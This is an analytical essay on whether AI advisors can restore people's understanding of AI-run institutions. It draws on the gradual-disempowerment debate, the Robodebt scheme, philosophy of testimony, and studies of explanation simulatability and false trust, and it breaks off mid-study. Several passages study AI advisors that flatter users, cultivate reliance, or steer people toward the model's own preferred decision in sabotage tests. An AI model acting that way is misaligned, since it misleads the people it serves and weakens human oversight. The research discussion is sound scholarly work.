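# AI advisors as a remedy for, or a channel of, human disempowerment

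## The lost understanding and the proposal to restore it with AI advisors

Structural AI risk is the risk that AI does harm by changing economies, governments and other institutions, without anyone misusing it or any single system going wrong. Most writing on large-scale danger from AI deals instead with people who use it for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, and with AI systems that pursue their own goals and abruptly seize control. Structural harm builds up through ordinary decisions. For example, a bank replaces its loan officers with software because the software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Its competitors do the same, and the regulator buys software to keep pace. Ten years later, no one at the banks or the regulator can say why one town gets credit and the next does not.

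The fullest account of such a process is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these institutions serve people tolerably well today, and give two reasons: people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. A state funded by taxes on wages has reason to educate its workers, and soldiers can refuse an order. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Once AI does the work, institutions no longer need people, and people also become less able to steer them,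 because a strike has no force if nobody needs the workers.

Competition is enough to cause this even if no AI system wants power, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that hands its decisions over to AI. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) doubts that the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power along with everyone else if their AI does what they want, and considers a small group of very powerful people the more likely result. Everyone outside that group would still face much the same practical problem of living under institutions that no longer need them and that they can no longer understand.

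### Why it matters whether people can follow

An AI-run system here means an institution or process in which AI or other automated software makes most of the decisions and people want those decisions explained. If a benefits office run this way turns down a man's disability claim, he has to find the mistake in the decision to contest it, which takes some idea of how the software weighed his case. A minister who wants the office to treat such claims better also needs to understand the software, because she has to predict what it will do if she changes a rule. Now suppose the software has learned to maximise the number of cases closed each month, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the correct and prompt decisions people want. The office can close more and more cases for years while getting worse at its job, and to correct this someone has to see how the proxy affects the software's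 decisions.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from a career-advice nonprofit, describes the same difficulty at the top of organisations. In its examples, officials realise that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully, and corporate boards go against their AI systems' advice, only for the share price to plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The boards keep all their formal powers but cannot tell which uses of them would do any good. Signs that the systems are drifting away from human interests may come only later.

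Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of understanding in every domain they discuss. Markets may become too fast and complex for people to make informed economic decisions or regulate those of others. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm. Laws may come to suit machines better than human readers. In culture, most people may get their picture of the world through large networks of AI systems whose objectives have little to do with human flourishing.

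Nobody understands a whole economy now, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a modest standard for how much people need to understand. It holds that they keep meaningful agency as long as they can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, even if they don't grasp every component. Some would accept even less understanding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said they had very little sense of what their own stocks were doing, and that many chief executives don't really understand most of what goes on in their companies. A commenter replied that shareholders collect the profits all the same. That is a fair point about today, but shareholders can do without this knowledge partly because auditors, analysts, journalists and courts follow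 the companies at least some of the time, and other people can question them about their reasons. If AI takes over those jobs too, no person will have the knowledge that shareholders lack.

### The case for asking an AI

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person asks to explain or interpret an AI-run system, or to say what to do about it. The man with the disability claim could give one his refusal letter and ask what went wrong. The minister could ask one to read the office's code and records and tell her what the software rewards. The idea is attractive because an AI-run system's speed and capacity make it hard for people to follow, and an advisor with the same speed and capacity would be good at following it.

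Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts of a world with superhuman AI, gave an early version of this proposal in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He discussed how trustworthy superhuman advisors could revolutionise government, and how credible ones could have let the world avoid COVID-19. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that many of the oversight problems in the 2025 paper seem real, but holds that giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests could fix them. People who own wealth or hold office could then push for decisions that are good for them, with truthful AI to explain where their interests lie. An 80,000 Hours profile lists a general form of this view among the reasons a person might not worry, but does not adopt it. On this view, if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced AI will help people through this one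 by default.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that good AI advice was the "biggest reason for hope", but gave two reasons why it might fail. The first is that coordination may stay hard even with good advice, since everyone can see a world war coming and still be unable to stop it. The second is that powerful institutions may not let citizens have AI that is wholly on their side. A government has little reason to tolerate an AI that organises effective protests against it, so ordinary people may get what Duvenaud called "hobbled civilian versions".

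In forum comments, Duvenaud has also conceded that the paper did not directly address an obvious objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt and others expect AI agents that are loyal to a person or organisation to start working on the problem of disempowerment themselves, on that principal's behalf. For Duvenaud, the open question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he says he isn't certain. In his example, neighbouring states in an arms race each have a superhuman diplomat, and the diplomats might end the race or might find more exotic ways to threaten one another.

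### Both sides in one paper

Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose something close to AI advisors. One of their ways to strengthen human influence is to develop AI delegates, which would advocate for people's interests with high fidelity while keeping up with the competition that is pushing people out. A delegate acts for a person and an advisor explains things to one, but the roles overlap because the person has to learn what the delegate is doing from somebody, most likely the delegate itself. The same list includes a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable, so that people can continue to navigate law, institutions and science for themselves.

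These two proposals conflict. Understandable outputs are meant to keep people able to manage alone, while delegates are meant for a world that moves too fast for people to do so. The paper also warns that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A rule limiting AI to what people can understand would probably sacrifice a lot of value.

Elsewhere, the paper treats reliance on AI help as a sign of disempowerment. It describes politicians who still officially make the decisions but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Official decisions become too complex for meaningful human review, and any review may depend on "yet more AI-driven cognition". In the worst case, citizens cannot understand or navigate the rules they live under without AI assistance, and the paper counts this as losing the ability to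 take part in the legal system as autonomous agents. By that standard, the man who wins his appeal with an advisor's help has already lost some of his autonomy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the passage about politicians and replies that all of it seems good if the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. Both sides expect people to rely heavily on AI advice, but they disagree about what people lose by doing so when the advice is good.

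Kulveit addressed the proposal directly in his own post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). The "shell game" is a habit he noticed in conversations about the paper. People told him that the state would make up for lost wages, and when he doubted the state, they said that culture and democratic institutions would hold it accountable. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each shifts the problem to another institution that is also coming to need people less. Another response, which he heard particularly from alignment researchers, was that future AI would solve the problem. He replies that people would then stay in control by doing exactly what the AIs tell them, but immediately calls this reply a strawman. Disempowerment may be one more problem that better thinking can solve.

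His serious answer depends on disempowerment being gradual. People won't be running loyal superhuman AIs in their garages. The smarter an AI is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government created it, and the process of creating it shapes what it is aligned to. By the time superhuman AI exists, weaker systems will have been at work inside those same institutions, making people less relevant and changing the institutions' incentives. Giving each individual a faithful advisor would first require a radical shift of power towards individuals, which is roughly what the advisor was supposed to bring about.

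This refutes the idea that an advisor would look at the economy from outside, but it doesn't show that the advisor's explanations would be wrong. Companies produce thermometers and medical textbooks for profit, and most of these products are accurate, largely because people can check them. Whether anyone can check an explanation of an AI-run system is a factual question that an argument about where advisors come from can't settle.

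In a long comment in the LessWrong discussion, one writer raises a related worry and argues both sides without settling on one. The hopeful side is that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask an AI what is coming and what they can do about it. The gloomy side is a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that serves the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom from nothing. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, their AI will leave it alone. Developers could build an AI that makes its users wiser, but they would then be designing it to change people in a direction the developers chose.

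### The remedy claim and the channel claim

The remedy claim is that AI advisors can give people back enough understanding of AI-run systems to influence them. This asks for more than useful advisors. It rests on five premises:

1. The advisor's account of the system is true.
2. People come to understand the system through that account, and do not merely feel that they do.
3. The advisor's makers have reason to make it honest, or competition supplies that reason.
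4. People can tell good explanations from bad.
5. The dependence that results does not itself cost people their influence.

Suppose the advisor tells the minister that the benefits office refuses most claims for lack of medical evidence. This could be false, because the refusal letters may cite missing evidence when the real cause is pressure to close cases. It could also be true but leave her unable to say what the office would do under a different rule, in which case she could repeat it in parliament but do little else with it. Duvenaud encountered a version of this problem when discussing tests for AI sabotage. He thinks people will be wrong about some important aspect of most situations, even after long consultation with a language model. If the test is only whether they end up making the right decision, the model's task is to persuade them to make whichever decision it rates as right,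 and its explanations become much less useful as a check on it.

The premises about honest makers and discerning users depend on each other. Competition rewards an honest advisor only if customers can recognise one, and they consult advisors because they can't understand the system themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favours the remedy on the whole, but in making the strongest case it can for the other side, it describes how such a market could go wrong. In this scenario, sellers offer AI that flatters its users in increasingly subtle ways. Truthful AI stays on sale, but few people want it. Most buyers prefer models that play down where society is heading and are reliable wherever reliability is easy to verify.

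Dependence on AI advisors could do harm even if everything else went well. People might lose the ability to manage without an accurate and honest advisor, or fall into trust lock-in, where widely used tools keep people's trust whether or not they deserve it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk, and derives conditions under which such an AI gains by cultivating reliance. There are already signs of deference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority figure and appeared to follow its scripts for value-laden personal decisions word for word.

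None of the five premises covers Duvenaud's worry about coordination. People could fully understand an AI-run system and still fail to act together, so the outcome could be bad even if the remedy claim is true.

The channel claim is that relying on AI advisors moves the loss of understanding to a new place and is itself a way of losing influence. Anyone who denies one or more of the premises holds some version of this claim, and which premises they deny matters in practice. Better engineering might fix advisors that give false accounts, but it could make dependence worse, since people have more reason to rely on a good advisor than on a bad one.

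## Understanding a system, as opposed to being told about it

A person who consults an AI advisor may come away with a recommendation, a true belief, a belief she has good reason to hold because she trusts the advisor, or an understanding of the system she asked about. Often a recommendation is all she needs. But the claim that AI advisors can remedy disempowerment is about influence, and these four outcomes differ greatly in how much they let her do with what the advisor told her.

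Robodebt, a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, shows the differences. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), established what the software did and who knew about it. Robodebt was automated but "was not technically an AI system", as a lawyer put it in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Its central calculation was a single division, yet it left hundreds of thousands of people with debts they couldn't make sense of.

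### How Robodebt produced debts

The Department of Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each welfare recipient, and software compared it with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department asked her to explain the difference online. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, if she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, often the whole tax year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that where the fortnightly average was higher than the income she had declared, the department inferred that she had under-reported and, unless she could show otherwise, demanded part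 of her benefits back.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring no income. The software averaged her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gave A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counted A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, and she appeared to owe money. She actually owed nothing, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when it is needed.

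Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose the woman asks an advisor what to do and it tells her to upload her payslips. This works if she has them. But the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, the debts went back as far as five years, and some employers had closed. If her payslips are gone, she can't tell from the recommendation what other evidence might be accepted. She also can't tell it from a bad recommendation, such as confirming her employer's figure. The department's first letter asked people to do that, and many did because the annual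 total was correct. Nobody had warned them that confirming it would trigger the averaging.

Her true belief that the debt is wrong gives her a reason to refuse to pay. But if an official correctly points out that the income figure came from the tax office and is accurate, she has no answer and may well change her mind. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to prove they did not owe it.

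If a welfare lawyer has told her that averaging can't prove a debt, she is justified in believing it, though she takes it on trust. She still can't answer the official, but she has a reason to stand firm and can send him to the lawyer.

If she understands the calculation, she can see that the official's point is true but irrelevant, because the dispute is about when she earned the money. She can then look for something to replace the payslips, since any record of when she was paid will help. She can also work out cases that nobody has explained to her. Averaging wouldn't harm someone who earned and declared A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had worked 20 fortnights at her old wage and claimed benefits for six, the software would have credited her with about A$1,538 in each of the six, so working longer would have made her look more dishonest in each fortnight on benefits. Her brother at university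 is probably at risk too. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so students' earnings are especially likely to be uneven.

### Believing on trust

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave the standard defence of epistemic dependence, which means believing something on the word of another person whose reasons one cannot check. Hardwig argues that such a belief is rational when the believer has good grounds for thinking that the other person has good grounds for it. On this view, the woman can rationally believe her lawyer's claim that averaging can't prove a debt. She doesn't know the case law and might not understand it, but she has reason to think that the lawyer has done the necessary inquiry.

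Her reason is odd, though, because it isn't evidence for *p*. The case against the debt gets no stronger when she learns that her lawyer has studied it. A critic could answer that good grounds for thinking someone has evidence are themselves evidence. Hardwig replies that if a second expert disagrees with the lawyer, only the lawyer's reasons count against that expert's, and the woman's trust adds nothing. He would also settle for the weaker claim that her reasons depend on the lawyer's. A chain of trust must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

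Hardwig goes further and holds that it is often irrational for laypeople to think for themselves, because someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson may raise objections, but she has to let the expert judge them unless she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig grants that this leaves her stuck when experts disagree, and that a phony or mistaken expert can give her good reasons to believe something false.

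Both of these things happened in Robodebt. Whiteford told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*) that he had warned about averaging in 2017. In April of that year the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the law's requirements. A citizen had excellent reasons to trust the Ombudsman, who had just investigated. But he had relied on the Department of Social Services, whose own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When he pressed for that advice, senior officials gave it to him with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of those officials had intentionally misled him.

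Hardwig's layperson should probably have deferred to the Ombudsman unless she suspected bad faith. But someone who had worked through the A$26,000 example would have known that the software could produce false debts, whatever the report concluded. That knowledge wouldn't have settled the legal question, but it would have given her a reason to keep asking it.

### Whether an advisor can hand over understanding

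Most philosophers accept that one person can give another knowledge just by telling her something, but many deny that the same is true of understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that the most a good teacher can do is "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope (quoted in *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd 2017, which argues against her). In Duncan Pritchard's example, a child asks why the family's house burned down, and his father tells him that the wiring was faulty. The child now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so according to Pritchard he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

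Alison Hills, another philosopher on this side, describes what the child lacks. In her view, understanding why something is so is a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation and give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the details differ. Someone who can only repeat that averaging doesn't prove a debt has none of these abilities. Abilities generally take some practice, and a speaker can't do that practice for the listener.

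Sliwa challenges Hills's account in *Understanding and Knowing*, defending the view that understanding is just knowledge. On that view, the child simply knows too little, and he will understand if his father goes on to tell him how wires overheat and why timber burns. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow for moral understanding because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Such experience may matter for institutions too. The designers of Robodebt consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare, and they seem not to have grasped what a sudden demand for thousands of dollars does to someone with very little money.

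Hills also allows that a person can understand why something is so without knowing why. De Losada's *Understanding Requires Knowledge* argues that this commits Hills to some very unattractive cases. If an unreliable chatbot happened to explain averaging correctly and the woman mastered the explanation, it would be debatable whether she *knew* why her debt was wrong, since she could easily have heard something false. That question would hardly matter at a hearing, because her argument would be as good as if a judge had taught it to her.

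The claim that nobody can pass on understanding also faces direct objections. One argument for it is that understanding is an intellectual achievement and simply taking someone's word is not. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* sets out replies to both premises. A dog owner who comes home to find the dog chewing a scrap of a shredded pillow understands at once why the pillow is shredded, and this is not much of an achievement. Taking someone's word can be hard work, because the listener has to grasp the concepts, interpret the speaker and judge whether to believe her. Hazlett is also unconvinced by the house fire example, because the child could just as naturally say that he understands why the house burned down but doesn't understand how the fire started.

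Boyd has the most useful proposal for judging advisors. Some understanding is easy, and speakers can pass it on directly. How easy it is also depends on the listener. A baseball fan can grasp from one sentence why a pitcher deliberately let a strong batter walk to first base, while a newcomer needs to learn the rules first. By this standard, Robodebt was easy for nearly everyone to understand, and a short message with a worked example would have been enough. If an AI-run benefits office weighed hundreds of factors, an advisor would have to teach people how it worked, because nobody would find it easy to understand.

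An AI may still be able to help people understand a system. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* argues that a speaker can't just give a listener an understanding of a whole subject, but that the two can build it through collaborative exchange. A chatbot has unlimited time for the follow-up questions this involves. It may not have to understand the subject itself. Malfatti (2019) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that a speaker can bring a listener to understand something the speaker doesn't, provided the speaker properly understands the theory or model used to explain it.

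### Who has to understand

The remedy claim would fail if it required every citizen to understand every AI-run system that affects her, because nobody has time for that. The people Robodebt hit hardest were also often the least able to study it. Still, someone who understands nothing about a system may never reach the people who could help. Recipients could ask a tribunal to review their debts, but the Royal Commission found that doing so required some understanding of what had happened, and that the department's documents made this virtually impossible to work out.

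A body of experts and advocates is a more realistic candidate, and Australia had one. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors from averaging in December 2016. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In November 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised the government against averaging, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The experts' understanding was probably necessary to end the practice, but it changed very little for three years.

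An institution might understand something collectively even if no one in it does. Hardwig considers a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He suggests that either each of them knows the result without having all the evidence, or none can say "I know" and only the group can say "we know". But a group's scattered knowledge is of little use if it never reaches the people who decide. The Australian government collectively had the relevant knowledge, since its lawyers knew the law and its programmers knew the calculation. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and a law firm's 2018 draft advice that averaging was not permissible was never finalized.

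The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme seems to have wanted both the public and outside experts to understand automated systems. It recommended that departments explain automated decisions to the public in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to "independent expert scrutiny", and that the government consider having a body audit such systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes. For AI advisors to count as a remedy, a reasonable minimum is that some people outside the organisation running a system understand it well, and that those affected can find these people and know enough to ask, while everyone else can rely on trust.

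### Relying on experts and relying on AI

If most people can rely on trust, why shouldn't they trust an AI? People have always depended on doctors, engineers and lawyers whose reasoning they couldn't check, and in Hardwig's example even physicists depend on one another this way. A critic who demands full understanding from AI advisors is asking for something human experts never provided.

This is a strong argument, but it relies on features of human expertise that may be missing when the expert is an AI. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because an expert's peers can test the arguments and will detect the bias. His chains of trust also end with people who have examined the evidence, as physicists had for each part of the physics result. It is already hard for a layperson to know how to choose between human experts. If one AI runs the benefits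 office and another explains it, there may also be no person in the chain who has the evidence and no human peer to test the explanation.

The grounds for trusting an expert also change when the expert is an AI. A patient can learn that her doctor trained for years and examined her. An AI might fluently describe the office's software without having inspected it, and its description could read the same as if it had. A human expert who lies also risks disgrace, which an AI does not, although people can sue the company that made it. Robodebt suggests that this difference in risk is smaller than it sounds. The finding that an official had misled the Ombudsman came nine years after the event, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

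In some ways an AI would have done better than the humans. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. A chatbot that knew the averaging rule could have walked each of the 20,000 people notified every week through their own figures. But the notices didn't include the rule, so at first the chatbot could only have guessed at it.

It can be rational to trust an AI advisor, and a well-tested one might deserve more trust than an Ombudsman whom officials have misled. But if people can check how an AI-run system works only by asking an AI, they can influence that system only while the AI's account is right. At least some people therefore need to understand the system themselves, even if their trust in the AI is justified.

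They need something close to Hills's set of abilities, whether or not those abilities are a kind of knowledge. A person understands an AI-run system to the extent that she can predict what it will do in cases nobody has described to her, detect errors in its decisions or in someone's account of them, and contest a decision with reasons that bear on how the system reached it. Contesting here means being able to make the case, while law and power determine whether anyone has to listen. She may have learned everything she knows from an AI, but the abilities have to be her own, so the natural test is to take the AI away and see what she can still do.

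## Measuring whether AI-assisted people understand

Testing people without the AI advisor is troublesome because researchers have to write new cases, work out the right answers and keep participants around after removing the advisor. More often, researchers ask people how well they understood, or test them while the explanation is still on the screen. People can score well on either measure even if they couldn't handle the cases without the advisor.

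### Self-ratings and quizzes

Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they can make an AI's explanations seem much more helpful than they are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its answer to a related question. With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

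Ratings are still worth collecting alongside a more objective measure because they record how sure people are. A claimant who is wrong about why the benefits office refused her will probably ask somebody if she is unsure, but will send off the wrong appeal if she is certain.

A quiz asks for facts about the system, such as what the office counts as medical evidence. It identifies people who have learned nothing, but someone can pass it by repeating a sentence from the explanation. Changing the details so that no sentence in the explanation contains the answer would fix this, and would turn the quiz into a prediction test.

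### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability is how well people can predict a system's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed it as a standard for explanations in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

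The weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation may give the answer away. A person can guess the outcome of a benefits claim from a letter about missing evidence without understanding how the benefits office decides. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual version to language models in 2023, and most later work follows their approach. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A user would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the user about the model.

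The usual score is the accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, so a misleading explanation gets a negative score. In Hong and Roth's study of volunteers, the score was two percentage points, and some of that gain could have come from taking a second look at the question. The volunteers' written reasons suggest the gain was so small because explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model went on to apply to the new question, but at other times a plausible detail drew people away from a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

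Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to AI judges, and explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random. This low agreement is a problem for much of the newer research, which uses AI predictors because they are cheaper than people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict another model's outputs and uses the predictor's score to approximate how useful an explanation would be to a human. Such a score can show that an explanation contains usable information, but not that a person could use it, and the volunteers mostly couldn't.

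The AI experiments can still reveal flaws in the measure itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had an AI judge predict how three small language models would answer reading-comprehension questions. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question raised the judge's rate of exact predictions on another question about the same passage by 18 to 24 percentage points. But reasoning from one model, Llama, also improved the judge's predictions of the other models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. So about three-quarters of the gain seems to have come from help with the passage rather than from anything particular to Llama.

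The same thing could easily happen with a benefits office. An advisor that explains disability law well will help a claimant predict the decisions of any office that mostly follows the law. But her predictions will be wrong when her office departs from the law, and those are the decisions she has reason to contest. A prediction test made up of ordinary claims would not reveal these errors.

An average score can also hide harm to the most capable users. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour. Their explanations helped weak AI predictors but hurt strong ones, because the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. If people respond the same way, an advisor could raise claimants' average score while making welfare lawyers worse at their jobs.

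Predictions are easiest to score when a system has few possible outputs. Limpijankit and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, however good the explanation. Benefits decisions are easier to score because the office either grants a claim or refuses it. Researchers can score predictions by running the system, without deciding whether its decisions are right. But this means the scores can't show whether people would notice a wrong decision. Someone might predict every refusal and wrongly think that all of them were proper.

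### Detecting wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and the researchers chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

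There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, and the third saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, which a different model wrote afterwards. The fifth read a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

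Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person accepts as correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

With two-sided explanations, participants accepted about 57 of every 100 answers, and about 23 of those 57 were wrong, so false trust was about 41%. The results for all five conditions were:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | False trust |
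| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The rejection rates in the table follow from the other figures. Because half the answers were right, overall accuracy is just the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. (The paper's own tables differ from one another by a point or so.)

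In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw two-sided explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw full traces, though the paper concludes that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved this ability. With two-sided explanations, people accepted 67.7% of right answers and rejected 53.1% of wrong ones, an average of 60.4%. With full traces, they accepted 76.0% and rejected 44.8%, which also averages 60.4%. People who saw both sides were more sceptical overall, and their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were each 8.3 percentage points lower.

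False trust was highest for the bare answer, so every kind of explanation reduced it, although the paper says only the two-sided explanation did. Palod and colleagues note the high baseline and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones. Summaries slightly improved both too, and in another of the paper's tables so did full traces, by 0.2 points on wrong answers.

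It isn't even clear that any of the explanations helped. Each condition produced about 200 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two conditions would be about 5 points, and the largest difference in the table is 6.6 points. Judgements by the same person are probably not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

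More scepticism can be useful even if people are no better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. A claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal may lose a year's income, while a hopeless appeal takes her a few afternoons. She should probably prefer the two-sided explanation, but someone checking an AI's restaurant recommendations should not.

How much scepticism is useful also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table. False trust would fall to about 3.5% with two-sided explanations, even though people were no better at judging answers. Overall accuracy would be about 67% with two-sided explanations and 74% with full traces, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%. People would presumably accept more answers if they knew the AI was usually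 right, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that false trust rates from studies with different AI error rates aren't comparable. Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time because false trust is rare when an AI is nearly perfect, which would make every kind of explanation appear to work well.

The results split by whether participants thought they could solve the problem may matter more for AI advisors than the headline result. When participants said they might solve a problem given time, two-sided explanations did best, with 64.0% accuracy against 47.4% for the bare answer. When they said they could not solve it, full traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations, at 58.9% against 56.7%. Most people facing an AI-run system are in the second group's position. The paper's sample problem, a calculus question that the AI answered correctly, suggests why an argument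 against the answer may not help them much. The argument lists possible errors, such as mistaking an even function for an odd one, and a reader who can't do the integral can't tell that the AI made none of them.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full traces, even though a model had written the one-sided arguments from just the problem and the answer, without access to R1's reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

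### Choosing what to do

People want to understand AI-run systems so that they can change what happens to them, so one possible test of understanding is whether they choose well. Researchers could ask a minister which of several rule changes would most reduce wrongful refusals, then run the software under each rule to see whether she chose the best one. But if she has just talked to an advisor, the choice may be the advisor's, so a good choice is evidence of good advice but doesn't always show that she understands the system.

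*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of an American wealth management platform before and after they took up its AI assistant. They moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds, which spread money over many companies. The return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average. An investor could get this benefit by learning why diversification reduces risk or by buying the fund that the assistant named, and the trading records would look the same.

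*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) measured both action and understanding, and the results for the two differed. The study surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group was told the recent inflation rate. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third got both, and a control group got neither.

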